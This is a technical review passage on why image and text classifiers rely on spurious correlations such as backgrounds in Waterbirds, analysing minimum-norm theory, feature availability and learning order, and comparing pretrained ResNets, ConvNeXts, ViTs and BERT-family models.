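### When the core feature is not noisy

The core-only model has to memorize a lot because the core number is noisy. In a photograph, however, the bird's shape nearly always determines the label. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why classifiers still use the background in such cases.

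Their simplest example has a core number equal to y and a spurious number equal to +B or −B. Every point then sits at one of four positions, and the separator must satisfy

    w_core + B · w_spu ≥ 1   and   w_core − B · w_spu ≥ 1

Adding the two inequalities gives w_core ≥ 1, so the shortest solution is w_core = 1 and w_spu = 0. The max-margin classifier therefore does not use the spurious number, however rare the minority is.

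The result is different on real data. Nagarajan and colleagues divided handwritten digits into two classes of five and represented each image with enough random features to make the classes linearly separable. They then added one spurious number that agreed with the label in more than half of the training images, and reversed the correlation at test time. The max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily as they strengthened the training correlation.

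They attribute this to a *geometric skew*. Separating many real images by their core features takes larger weights than separating a few, so the classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the spurious attribute for the majority and the core features only for the minority. They also identify a *statistical skew*, which makes gradient descent slow to remove weight from the spurious attribute even where the max-margin solution would not use it. Their argument doesn't depend on overparameterization, so it explains why a classifier uses the spurious attribute but not why a bigger one would use it more.

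The scale of the spurious feature matters too. If a feature's values are five times as large, a weight one-fifth the size has the same effect on the output and adds only one twenty-fifth as much to the squared norm. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* includes a theorem for a linear model with a scaled-up spurious feature and example-specific noise that it can use to memorize. If the scaling is large enough, the model trained with ERM predicts the spurious attribute on new points even when the majority is only slightly more than 50.1% of the data. The severe imbalance in Sagawa and colleagues' theorem is therefore not always necessary.

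There is some evidence that deep networks also memorize. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons that is critical for fitting minority training examples, and links these neurons to the networks' poor accuracy on new minority examples.

### Ridge regression and the effect of width under ordinary training

A preference for small weights can cause reliance on the spurious attribute even when a model has no room to memorize. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, by Bombari and Mondelli, shows this for linear regression. Each input has a core part u and a spurious part v, and the label y depends only on u, plus some noise. To measure reliance on v, they keep v and replace u with an unrelated core part ũ:

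    C = Cov( f(ũ, v), y )

Here y is the label of the original image. Suppose the original shows a boat on water, and we replace the boat with a truck. If the model's output still tends to follow the label "boat", the model must be using the water. C is zero for a model that ignores v.

They fit the regression with a *ridge* penalty, which adds λ times the squared length of the weights to the average squared error. Without the penalty, and with more examples than input numbers, least squares recovers the true weights apart from an error due to label noise. The true weights are zero on v, so C is zero on average. Sharing weight between correlated numbers reduces the penalty, because two weights of ½ have half the squared length of a single weight of 1, so some of the weight moves to v.

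Bombari and Mondelli derive a formula for C that is accurate when both the number of examples and the number of inputs are large. Its behaviour is easiest to see with just one core number and one spurious number, each with variance 1, and a correlation r between them. The formula then becomes

    C = r²·τ / ((1 + τ)² − r²)

where τ is an effective penalty that grows with λ and is close to λ when data are plentiful. C starts at zero, peaks at τ = √(1 − r²), and falls back towards zero as a heavy penalty shrinks all the weights. For r = 0.9, the peak is about 0.28. The best predictor that used only the spurious number would have a C of 0.81.

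Reliance also depends on the *spectrum* of the spurious part, which is how its variance divides among independent directions. The pixels of a plain background tend to change together, so a few directions hold most of the variance. Bombari and Mondelli's upper bound on C rises with the variance in the direction that has the most, and falls when more of v's variance is independent of u. They tested this on photographs of boats and trucks by processing the backgrounds to spread their variance more evenly. The more evenly they spread it, the less the regression relied on the background.

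Their results also imply that tuning λ on ordinary test data involves a trade-off. Given enough data and a core part whose numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance, they prove that the λ with the lowest in-distribution loss lies in a range where C is positive and still rising. Using the background improves predictions as long as boats in the test data also tend to appear on water, so the λ that does best on average leaves the model relying on it to some extent.

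To study overparameterization, they turn to random features, as in Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, but with squared loss and no reweighting. If the number of features p is much larger than the number of examples n, the model's output on a new input is close to that of a linear ridge regression with the penalty

    λ_eff = (2d/n) · (μ̃²/μ₁²)  +  (2d/(μ₁²·p)) · λ

The input has 2d numbers, and μ₁² and μ̃² measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the function applied to each random feature. When λ is zero, only the first term remains. A wide random-feature model without a penalty therefore behaves like a penalized linear model and picks up some of the spurious correlation.

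In the proof, the nonlinear part makes each example more similar to itself but adds almost nothing to its similarity to other examples. This has the same effect as giving each example its own orthogonal noise vector, so the nonlinear part acts much like the noise numbers in Sagawa and colleagues' model.

In simulations with 2,000 examples of 800 numbers each, the effective penalty was about 0.05 with tanh, a standard nonlinear function, and the model clearly relied on v. With an almost linear function, the effective penalty was about 0.005 and the model hardly relied on v. Two-layer neural networks trained on coloured digits and on the boats and trucks also relied on the spurious part when the ridge penalty was almost zero.

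This argument concerns wide models under ERM, but it doesn't show that reliance on the spurious attribute keeps growing with width. When λ is zero, p does not appear in the formula, so once the model is wide enough, more features should make almost no difference. When λ is positive, more features lower the effective penalty towards a fixed minimum. Bombari and Mondelli establish a difference between a very wide nonlinear model and an unpenalized linear one, whereas Sagawa and colleagues compare smaller and larger models of the same kind.

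### Features that are easy to extract

A feature's scale and spectrum both affect how easily a model can use it, separately from how well it predicts the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call ease of use *availability* and how well the feature predicts the label *predictivity*. They generated inputs of 100 numbers from a core feature and a shortcut feature, controlling the availability and predictivity of each. They then measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than a statistically optimal classifier would.

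Networks sometimes relied more on the less predictive feature if it was available enough. In the experiment on architecture, the core feature predicted the label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's scale was 64 times as large. Deeper networks were more biased towards the shortcut. In another test, with two equally predictive features, networks with nonlinear activation functions were more biased than a linear network of the same shape. Hermann and colleagues also varied width, but the trend they report is for depth. Making a network larger may therefore have different effects depending on whether it gains layers or channels.

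They also prove that a very wide two-layer network with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, is biased towards the more available of two equally predictive features, while a linear network is not. The proof approximates the ReLU network's behaviour with a quadratic function and assumes that examples within a class vary little. The bias appears only in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the theorem establishes the direction of the bias but gives little indication of how large it is in practice.

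The image tests used a ResNet-18. When a coloured circle and a coloured square both predicted the label, the network favoured whichever was larger in the image, even when the larger one was somewhat less predictive. As the background became more predictive in images sampled from Waterbirds, the network's accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much faster than an optimal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on those birds. These tests support the idea that backgrounds are highly available, but they do not compare networks of different sizes.

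Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, reach a less favourable conclusion about linear networks. They model the training data as clusters, with most of the data in clusters that share the spurious attribute, and break the network's output into components that it learns at different speeds. The components aligned with the largest clusters are the fastest. When the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the final weight on the component for cluster k has the size

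    π_k·‖μ_k‖ / (σ² + π_k·‖μ_k‖²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, μ_k is its centre and σ² is the average variance within clusters. If σ² is zero, π_k cancels out and the size of the cluster does not matter. With σ² = 1 and centres at distance 1, a cluster with 45% of the data has a weight of about 0.31 and one with 5% has a weight of about 0.05. The variance within clusters works like a ridge penalty and has more effect on small clusters.

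This may explain the disagreement with Hermann and colleagues' theorem, which assumes little variation within classes. Lim and colleagues consider that assumption risky because real clusters are spread out. They also show that the preference can persist when training limits the margin. So the max-margin argument is probably not the whole explanation, even for linear networks.

### The order in which features emerge

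A network may also rely on the spurious attribute because it learns that attribute first, which weakens the training signal for learning anything else. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studied this with inputs made of +1s and −1s. In one experiment, the core feature was the product of ten of these numbers, and the spurious feature, which is much easier to learn, was the product of four others. The two features agreed in 90% of examples. The two-layer network was trained on fresh examples throughout, so it had no fixed training set to memorize.

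The simpler the spurious feature, the longer the network generally took to learn the core feature. A stronger correlation had little effect up to a threshold and then caused a long delay. Qiu and colleagues explain the delay with a calculation. Let q be the share of examples on which the two features agree. Once the network has learned to use the spurious feature as well as possible, it assigns probability q to the correct label for majority examples and 1 − q for minority examples. The strength of the learning signal from an example is one minus that probability, so the average is

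    q·(1 − q) + (1 − q)·q = 2q(1 − q)

Before training, the average was ½, so the signal for the core feature is 4q(1 − q) times as strong as it would be without the spurious correlation. This factor is 0.36 for q = 0.9 and about 0.04 for q = 0.99.

With unlimited data, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly despite the delay, even at q = 0.99. With limited data, slower learning went together with worse final performance. The network also kept the spurious feature after learning the core one, and largely separate sets of neurons represented the two. Retraining the last layer reduced the weight on the spurious neurons, which suggests how DFR can work without changing the features.

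Their analysis also suggests how a larger network could do better. Neurons that have specialized in the spurious feature can stop receiving any signal about the core feature, so they use up part of the network's capacity. A small network might have too few neurons left to learn the core feature at all. Extra width would then help, which is the opposite of its effect in Sagawa and colleagues' model, but this implication of the theory was not tested at different widths.

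Qiu and colleagues' calculations assume that the network has already reached certain stages of training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a result for a whole training run. In its setup, the label depends on whether two numbers in the input differ, and a third number usually matches the label. A two-layer ReLU network learns the third number first and exponentially fast. Its large margins on majority examples, where the third number matches the label, then suppress learning of the true rule. As the number of inputs grows, majority accuracy approaches 100% and minority accuracy approaches zero. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule without the spurious number.

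The proof requires the minority share to shrink faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs d grows. In simulations with a large enough fixed minority share, the network eventually classified both groups correctly. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a simplified version with a fixed minority share ε, in which the core feature grows at the rate 2ε(1 − ε)·log((1 − ε)/ε). That rate is about 0.40 for a 10% minority and 0.09 for a 1% minority, so the core feature takes several times as long to catch up when the minority is 1%.

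The main theorem holds for a wide range of network widths, so adding neurons within that range doesn't prevent the failure. Both the theorem and Qiu and colleagues' experiment use fresh examples at every training step, so a network can learn to rely on a spurious attribute without memorization. Even a network too small to memorize its training set may rely on one.

### Learned and pretrained features

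Most of these models hold fixed something that changes when a real network grows. In Sagawa and colleagues' linear model, increasing N adds only noise numbers, so the model can memorize more but can't recognize the bird any better. Random-feature models don't learn their features, and the features of the very wide networks in Hermann and colleagues' theorem barely change during training. The networks analysed by Qiu and colleagues and by LaBonte and Muthukumar do learn features, but they have only two layers and start from random weights. Their core and spurious features also occupy separate parts of the input.

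None of the theory includes pretraining, which could change the result by making the core feature less noisy. In the example with 1,000 points and a 5% minority, if a better feature extractor halved the standard deviation of the core noise from 1 to 0.5, the squared norm of the best core-only solution would fall from 462/s to about 74/s, well below the 190/s of the best spurious-only solution. By the minimum-norm argument, the model should then favour the core feature, even though the imbalance and the capacity to memorize are unchanged.

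## The case that larger pretrained models learn better core features

Izmailov and colleagues compared many pretrained networks to find out which were better feature extractors. They fine-tuned each network with ERM on data containing a spurious correlation, then scored its features with DFR. The highest scores on Waterbirds and CelebA came from a network with roughly eight times as many parameters as the ResNet-50 that most earlier studies had used.

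### The survey

Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 on each of WILDS-FMOW and CXR-14. The models ranged from ResNet-18 and the 2012 convolutional network AlexNet to ConvNeXt-XLarge and ViT-Huge. Most were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-22k, or ImageNet-22k followed by ImageNet-1k.

Izmailov and colleagues trained all the models on a given dataset with the same settings, such as 100 passes through Waterbirds and 20 through CelebA. They took these settings from earlier work on ResNet-50 and did not tune them for other architectures. They note that some vision transformers did poorly as a result, so the survey may understate what large transformers can do.

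The best DFR worst-group accuracies were well above those of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k:

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | Best model | Which model was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.1% | 97.2% | ConvNeXt-Large, ImageNet-22k then ImageNet-1k |
| CelebA | 89.4% | 92.2% | ConvNeXt-Large, ImageNet-22k then ImageNet-1k |
| WILDS-FMOW | 41.6% | 50.6% | ConvNeXt-Small, ImageNet-22k |

On Waterbirds, worst-group error fell from 8.9% to 2.8%. When Izmailov and colleagues instead kept the standard network for each dataset and replaced ERM with reweighting or group DRO, the DFR score improved by at most one or two points. The choice of network therefore seems to affect the features more than the choice of objective does. Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy also generally had higher DFR scores.

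The gain on CelebA is the least certain of the three. If the worst group is blond men, who are rare, an accuracy near 90% probably has a standard error of about two points. The 92.2% is also the highest of 78 noisy scores, so it is likely to be too high. Izmailov and colleagues' published evaluation script, *dfr_evaluate_spurious.py*, adds some noise because it selects the L1 penalty strength using a single random split of the validation data.

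A more basic problem is that these comparisons change several things at once. ConvNeXt-Large has more parameters, a newer design and more pretraining than ResNet-50. On FMOW, Izmailov and colleagues used ConvNeXt-Small because the larger versions took too much compute. It has only about twice as many parameters as ResNet-50, so the nine-point gain there could owe more to design and pretraining than to size.

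### Comparing sizes with the same pretraining

A cleaner test would compare different sizes of one architecture with the same pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues trained the models needed, but they published the results as scatter plots whose symbols mostly show the architecture and type of pretraining. ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 share a symbol, so readers can't tell which did better.

In *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) report a separate Waterbirds score for each model size. They froze a range of pretrained networks and trained a linear classifier on the embeddings from each, averaging the results over three random seeds. Unlike in DFR, the classifier learned from the ordinary, imbalanced training set, so its score depends on how easily it can read the bird from the embeddings compared with the background. The scores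 are lower than DFR's, with a frozen ResNet-50 scoring 69.7% rather than about 88%.

Among ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.2% for ResNet-18 to 69.7% for ResNet-50, then fell to 68.0% for ResNet-101 and 67.1% for ResNet-152. ResNet-50's longer embedding may explain part of the rise. RegNetY, another family of convolutional networks, showed no clear trend. Its seven sizes scored between 62.2% and 67.5%, and the second smallest scored highest.

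Mehta and colleagues got different results with networks pretrained on more data. In SWAG pretraining, a network learns to predict the hashtags on a very large collection of photographs. Some of the SWAG networks were then trained on ImageNet as well. In the table, the number after RegNetY measures the computation needed per image, and the number after each ViT is the width of its patches in pixels.

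| Network | ImageNet | SWAG | SWAG, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY-16GF | 64.6% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| RegNetY-32GF | 67.2% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| RegNetY-128GF | – | 84.4% | 87.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 65.3% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | 66.7% | 78.9% | 87.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | – | 82.1% | 90.1% |

With SWAG pretraining, accuracy rose with size in both families. RegNetY-128GF has nearly eight times as many parameters as RegNetY-16GF and scored 3.6 points higher. But the type of pretraining made a bigger difference. Switching from ImageNet to SWAG pretraining raised RegNetY-16GF's score by 16 points.

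Size also seems to help more when the pretraining is more extensive. Moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16 added 1.4 points with ImageNet, 4.1 with SWAG and 9.3 with both. Only the 9.3-point gain is large compared with the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of up to 2.4 points. The step to ViT-H/14 is harder to interpret because it also uses smaller patches, and patch size can matter a lot. With ImageNet pretraining, ViT-B/16 beat ViT-B/32 by 7.5 points, although the change from 32 pixels to 16 is much bigger than the change from 16 to 14.

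*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) also reports gains with model size for CLIP, a family of models that learn from images and their captions. On a version of Waterbirds with no minority images in the training set, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% for the Base size, 93.7% for Large and 94.0% for Huge. These scores come from a method that makes the embedding less sensitive to the background, so they aren't comparable with DFR scores, but they too suggest that most of the gain comes before the largest size.

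### Where the features come from

A network could have a high DFR score because it learned the core feature during fine-tuning or because it had already learned it during pretraining. To distinguish these, Izmailov and colleagues ran DFR on each model twice, once with its original pretrained weights and once after fine-tuning. In the first run, only the new last layer was trained on the target dataset.

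On Waterbirds, most models gained little or nothing from fine-tuning. The ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k scored 88.2% without training on Waterbirds, and fine-tuning can raise this to 92.9%. A ConvNeXt-Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k went from 94% to 94.3%. Each of the two waterbird groups has 642 test images, so if one of them was the worst group, the 0.3-point gain is about two images.

The 97.2% in the survey came from a different ConvNeXt-Large checkpoint, pretrained further on ImageNet-1k after ImageNet-22k. The two checkpoints have the same architecture and size, so the 2.9-point difference between their fine-tuned scores must come from pretraining or chance. This difference is almost half of the 6.1-point gap between the ResNet-50 and the best model. Izmailov and colleagues don't give a figure for the second checkpoint before fine-tuning, so its starting point may differ from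 the 94%.

These results limit what Waterbirds can show about learning under a spurious correlation. The survey shows that fine-tuning on imbalanced images preserves a network's existing information about birds, but not that a large network would have learned that information from those images.

Fine-tuning helped more on the other image datasets, where it raised the DFR score of every model. On CelebA, a ConvNeXt-XLarge pretrained on ImageNet-22k reached 88.3% without fine-tuning, close to the ResNet-50's 89.4% after fine-tuning. The best fine-tuned model reached 92.2%, but it was a different checkpoint from the ConvNeXt-XLarge, so the 3.9-point difference between them doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning alone.

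Izmailov and colleagues repeated the test with s-DFR, which predicts the spurious attribute. On CelebA, gender became harder to predict from many of the embeddings during fine-tuning, even though it was correlated with the label. On Waterbirds and FMOW, they found no consistent change in how well the embeddings encoded the spurious attribute.

### Bird species in the pretraining data

Pretraining data, rather than model size, may explain the Waterbirds scores. Izmailov and colleagues point out that ImageNet-22k includes many of the Waterbirds species among its classes, so a network pretrained on it has already learned to tell those species apart, using labelled photographs without the benchmark's artificial correlation. The best model in the survey had both this pretraining and far more parameters than the ResNet-50, so its lead can't be credited to size. Izmailov and colleagues conclude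 that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of feature learning, especially for models with large-scale pretraining.

Some of the CUB bird photographs used in Waterbirds also appear in ImageNet. Caltech, which publishes CUB, warns that the test images may be in ImageNet pretraining data. *Overlap Between ImageNet and CUB* reports 23 identical pairs in a comparison with about 1.3 million ImageNet images, and mentions another check that found 22 duplicates among CUB's 5,794 test images. The comparison looked for identical files, so it would have missed resized or cropped copies, and it did not cover all of ImageNet-22k. But 22 images are only 0.4% of the test set, so the shared species are probably a much bigger problem than the shared photographs.

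Shared species can't fully explain the differences within a column of Mehta and colleagues' results, because the networks in a column had the same kind of pretraining. A larger network may learn more about birds from the same photographs. That would be a real benefit of size, but it would depend on the pretraining data covering the task.

Pretraining can also add spurious correlations. *ModelDiff* (2022) compares networks trained on Waterbirds with and without ImageNet pretraining. The pretrained networks relied less on the colour yellow as a sign of a landbird, but more on human faces. Inserting patches of faces into the backgrounds affected the two kinds of network differently, and larger patches widened the difference. Worst-group accuracy could easily miss a reliance on faces, because the Waterbirds groups are not defined by faces.

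### Evidence from faces, satellite images and text

Results on the other datasets partly address the objection about bird species. On CelebA, a ResNet-50 trained from random weights reached a DFR score of about 86%, compared with about 88% for one pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Models can therefore learn most of the information about hair colour from CelebA alone, which makes prior knowledge a less likely explanation for the best model's score. However, this leaves less room for improvement, and the best model's lead over the ResNet-50 is small compared with the likely noise.

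FMOW is a harder test because satellite images don't resemble the photographs in ImageNet. In the same comparison, pretraining still raised a ResNet-50's DFR score from about 28% to about 44%. This suggests that pretraining can improve core features even when the pretraining data don't contain the target classes.

But a high score means something different on FMOW than on Waterbirds, because FMOW's groups are regions and a model can do well in all of them without ignoring the region. DFR also adjusts the last layer to newer images, since the training images date from before 2016 and the validation and test images from 2016 and 2017. The score of 50.6% shows that ConvNeXt-Small has good features for classifying land use in the hardest region, but it is weaker evidence that the network represents a core feature well when a misleading feature competes with it.

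CXR-14 adds little to the case. Izmailov and colleagues had no images of healthy patients with chest drains, so they could not build a balanced set. They instead retrained the last layer on all the validation data, which often brought little improvement.

The text results are more informative about size. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes each of BERT and DeBERTa, which are transformers pretrained on text, on the sentence pairs in MultiNLI. They measured DFR worst-group accuracy before and after fine-tuning, as well as base worst-group accuracy:

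| Model | DFR before fine-tuning | DFR after fine-tuning | Base worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 37.4% | 73.8% | 66.1% |
| BERT-Large | 34.4% | 76.6% | 70.6% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 58.5% | 82.3% | 80.4% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 61.8% | 84.8% | 81.2% |

MultiNLI has three labels, so random guessing would give about 33% accuracy. Both BERT models were close to that before fine-tuning, so a linear layer could extract almost no information about the label from their embeddings. BERT-Large started slightly lower than BERT-Base and finished higher, so its advantage appeared during training on data with the spurious correlation. In Waterbirds, by contrast, most of the bird information was already in the embeddings before fine-tuning.

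Pretraining still matters. When Izmailov and colleagues trained BERT-Base from random weights, its DFR score was only 45.4%. The models seem to have learned about language in pretraining and turned that knowledge into usable features during fine-tuning, which the larger BERT did somewhat better. Both sizes were pretrained on the same text, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of size than comparing ConvNeXt-Large with ResNet-50.

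The larger model in each pair also had higher base worst-group accuracy, so the benefit did not depend on retraining the last layer. The negation words were harder to decode from the larger models' embeddings, with the s-DFR score falling from 83.6% for BERT-Base to about 80% for BERT-Large, and from about 80% for DeBERTa-Base to 68.3% for DeBERTa-Large. In this test, the larger models encoded the core feature more clearly and the spurious attribute less clearly. One would expect the opposite if extra size mainly strengthened the shortcut.

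The gains from size are modest, though, at 2.8 points for BERT and 2.5 for DeBERTa. Izmailov and colleagues report them without error bars, and BERT-Base averaged 72.6% in another of their experiments with slightly different training settings, so training details could account for part of these gains. Moving from BERT-Base to DeBERTa-Base added 8.5 points, about three times the gain from using the larger version of either model. DeBERTa differs from BERT in architecture and pretraining, and it received longer inputs, up to 220 tokens instead of 150, so the comparison doesn't show which of these changes was responsible.

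## Whether vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks

Comparisons between vision transformers and convolutional networks have the same problem as the comparison between BERT and DeBERTa: the networks usually differ in more than their architecture.

Either family could plausibly be more robust. Convolutional layers are built on the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in the image. A vision transformer has to learn this from data, and attention between distant patches might also make it easier to connect the label to the background. But the same attention could help it combine evidence about the bird from across the image.

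Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, found that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks after pretraining on a large dataset but less robust after pretraining on a smaller one. Later results fit the finding for the smaller dataset better.

### Results with ImageNet-21k pretraining

Ghosal and colleagues compared three sizes of ViT with three BiT ("Big Transfer") networks, which are ResNets that Google researchers adapted for large-scale pretraining. The widest BiT is a ResNet-50 with three times the usual number of channels in each layer, which gives it about nine times as many parameters. All six networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which is essentially the same collection as ImageNet-22k, and then fine-tuned with ERM.

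The experiments used Waterbirds and a task based on CelebA in which the label is whether a person has grey hair. Of the 4,010 grey-haired people in the training set, 3,208 (80%) are men, so gender is the spurious attribute. In the usual CelebA task, 94% of the blond people are women, so scores on the two CelebA tasks are not comparable.

They also tested directly whether changing the background changes a network's answer. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto both a land scene and a water scene, then measured

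    consistency(f) = Pr[ f(x̄) = f(x) | f(x) = y ]

where x̄ shows the same bird as x on the other kind of background. A classifier that used only the background would score 0%.

| Network | Parameters | Waterbirds worst-group accuracy | Grey-hair worst-group accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 5.6M | 71.7% | 88.6% | 77.6% |
| ViT-Small | 21.8M | 85.5% | 91.5% | 93.3% |
| ViT-Base | 86.1M | 89.3% | 94.1% | 93.9% |
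| BiT ResNet-50 | 23.5M | 75.1% | 87.7% | 88.9% |
| BiT ResNet-101 | 42.5M | 77.5% | 89.3% | 92.2% |
| BiT ResNet-50, triple width | 211M | 80.5% | 89.8% | 92.9% |

ViT-Small scored 10 points higher on Waterbirds than the standard BiT ResNet-50, which is nearly the same size. ViT-Base scored 9 points higher than the widest BiT, though it has less than half as many parameters. The accuracies are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of two points or less on Waterbirds, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

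Larger networks did better in both families, even though every network except ViT-Tiny fitted all the training images. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger networks did worse once they were large enough to fit all the training data, but they trained with reweighting. ViT-Tiny reached only 81.6% accuracy on its worst training group, so its low test score is partly due to a failure to learn the task.

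The transformers' advantage was smaller on the other two measures. On grey hair, ViT-Base led the widest BiT by about 4 points. ViT-Tiny's grey-hair score is uncertain because it varied by almost 4 points between runs, and Ghosal and colleagues give it as 84.6% in another table. On consistency, ViT-Base led by only one point. This measure averages over all birds, about three-quarters of which are landbirds, so it is less sensitive to the rarest group than worst-group accuracy. The test also used 11,788 pairs, the same as the number of images in the whole CUB dataset, so it presumably included training birds, which a network could answer consistently because it had memorized them.

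In another test, Ghosal and colleagues showed the Waterbirds networks photographs of land and water without any birds. A network that relies on the background might be as confident about an empty lake as about a duck. They measured confidence with an energy score, calculated from the network's outputs, and reported the AUC, here the chance that a Waterbirds test image gets a higher confidence than an empty scene. ViT-Base reached 91.0% and the widest BiT 59.0%, while random guessing would give 50%. But when they showed photographs of bald men to the networks trained on grey hair, the AUCs were close, at 88.4% and 85.3%. Energy scores also depend on the scale of a network's outputs, which can keep growing during training, and the transformers trained for longer.

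Ghosal and colleagues attribute the transformers' robustness to better generalization from the few minority examples. To test this, they removed increasing shares of the 56 images of waterbirds on land from the training set and fine-tuned ViT-Small and the standard BiT ResNet-50 on the rest. Both got worse, but the BiT network declined faster and was close to random guessing when only about five of these images remained. The result supports their explanation for one pair of similarly sized networks and shows that the transformer still needed minority examples.

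### Results with ImageNet-1k pretraining

The order reversed when Ghosal and colleagues used networks pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet-1k. For the transformers, they used DeiT, which has the same architecture as ViT but a pretraining procedure designed for smaller datasets.

| Network | Waterbirds worst-group accuracy | Grey-hair worst-group accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 41.8% | 85.7% | 71.1% |
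| DeiT-Small | 46.7% | 87.1% | 74.3% |
| DeiT-Base | 44.6% | 88.0% | 71.9% |
| BiT ResNet-50 | 63.5% | 90.9% | 78.7% |
| BiT ResNet-101 | 64.9% | 90.2% | 80.8% |
| BiT ResNet-50, triple width | 60.3% | 88.3% | 77.8% |

Every DeiT scored below every BiT on all three measures. On Waterbirds, the best DeiT scored almost 14 points below the worst BiT.

Larger models also no longer did reliably better. DeiT-Base had higher average accuracy than DeiT-Small on Waterbirds but lower worst-group accuracy. The widest BiT network did worst on both tasks, and on the grey hair task, scores fell steadily as the BiT networks grew. Some of these differences are only two or three points, and Ghosal and colleagues give no standard deviations for them, so they could partly be noise.

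Tripling the width of the BiT ResNet-50 raised its Waterbirds score by 5 points with ImageNet-21k pretraining but lowered it by 3 points with ImageNet-1k. We would expect this from the minimum-norm argument if better pretraining makes the core feature less noisy. But the experiment didn't measure memorization, so other explanations are possible.

More pretraining helped the transformers most. Moving from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k raised the Waterbirds score of the Base transformer by 45 points and that of the widest BiT by 20. The bird species in the larger dataset may explain much of both gains. The pretraining labels don't cover grey hair, and on that task the Base transformer gained 6 points and the widest BiT 1.5, while the standard BiT ResNet-50 lost 3. The transformers therefore seem to benefit more from extra pretraining even when the labels don't cover the task, but the benefit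 is much smaller than on Waterbirds.

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the reversal to the built-in assumptions convolutional networks make about images. They argue that without much pretraining, transformers are more likely to memorize training examples and pick up spurious correlations. This is plausible, but DeiT and ViT also differ in the data augmentation used in pretraining, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the number of images.

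Augmentation can affect how well a network represents the bird. Izmailov and colleagues found that fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with Random Erasing, which replaces a random block of each training image with grey, lowered its DFR score. They suggest that the block is more likely to hide the whole bird than the whole background. DeiT also uses Random Erasing, but during pretraining on ImageNet, where objects often fill more of the picture and the effect may be different.

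### Differences in fine-tuning

Even with the same pretraining data, Ghosal and colleagues did not fine-tune the two families in the same way:

| Setting | ViT | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Initial learning rate | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Training steps | 1,000 (Tiny and Small) or 2,000 (Base) | 500 |
| Approximate passes through Waterbirds | 107 or 214 | 53 |

They also enlarged the images to 384 by 384 pixels for the transformers, and they don't give a resolution for the BiT networks.

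Their own results suggest that the length of training could matter. When they fine-tuned ViT-Small on Waterbirds, its average test accuracy stopped improving after about 30 passes through the data, but its accuracy on minority images kept rising until about 50. They trained the BiT networks for about 53 passes, at one-tenth the learning rate. By then the networks had fitted every training image, but their accuracy on new minority images might still have been rising.

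*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) shows how large such effects can be by comparing a ResNet-50 with two versions of ViT-Base on Waterbirds. It reports worst-group accuracy after ERM and after the paper's own method, evidential alignment. This method retrains the last layer on held-out data without group labels and weights misclassified examples by the network's uncertainty.

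| Network | Pretraining | ERM | Evidential alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 72.6% | 92.2% |
| ViT-Base | ImageNet-1k | 49.4% | 86.4% |
| ViT-Base | ImageNet-21k | 69.9% | 86.8% |

With ImageNet-1k pretraining, the transformer was again far behind the convolutional network. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, ViT-Base scored 69.9%, whereas Ghosal and colleagues report 89.3% for an architecture with the same name, pretraining dataset and training objective. This ViT-Base did worse than a ResNet-50 with much less pretraining, and it was still behind after the last layer of each network was retrained.

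The 19-point difference between the two ViT-Base scores must come from details such as the exact pretrained weights, the image resolution or the fine-tuning settings. Ye and colleagues list detailed settings for ResNet-50 and BERT but none for the vision transformers, so it's impossible to tell which detail was responsible. The difference is about twice as large as the 9- and 10-point leads that Ghosal and colleagues found for transformers over BiT networks, so leads of that size could easily come from differences in training.

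Convolutional networks can also reach such high scores. In Izmailov and colleagues' survey, ConvNeXt-Large, the convolutional network with the highest DFR score, had a base worst-group accuracy of 88.9% on Waterbirds, 0.4 points below Ghosal and colleagues' ViT-Base. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, the standard error from the test set alone is about 1.2 points, so the two scores are effectively equal.

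This result shows that a modern convolutional network can be as robust as a transformer, but not that it can do so at the same size, because ConvNeXt-Large has more than twice as many parameters as ViT-Base. The BiT networks are based on an older design, which may explain their lower scores better than their use of convolution does.

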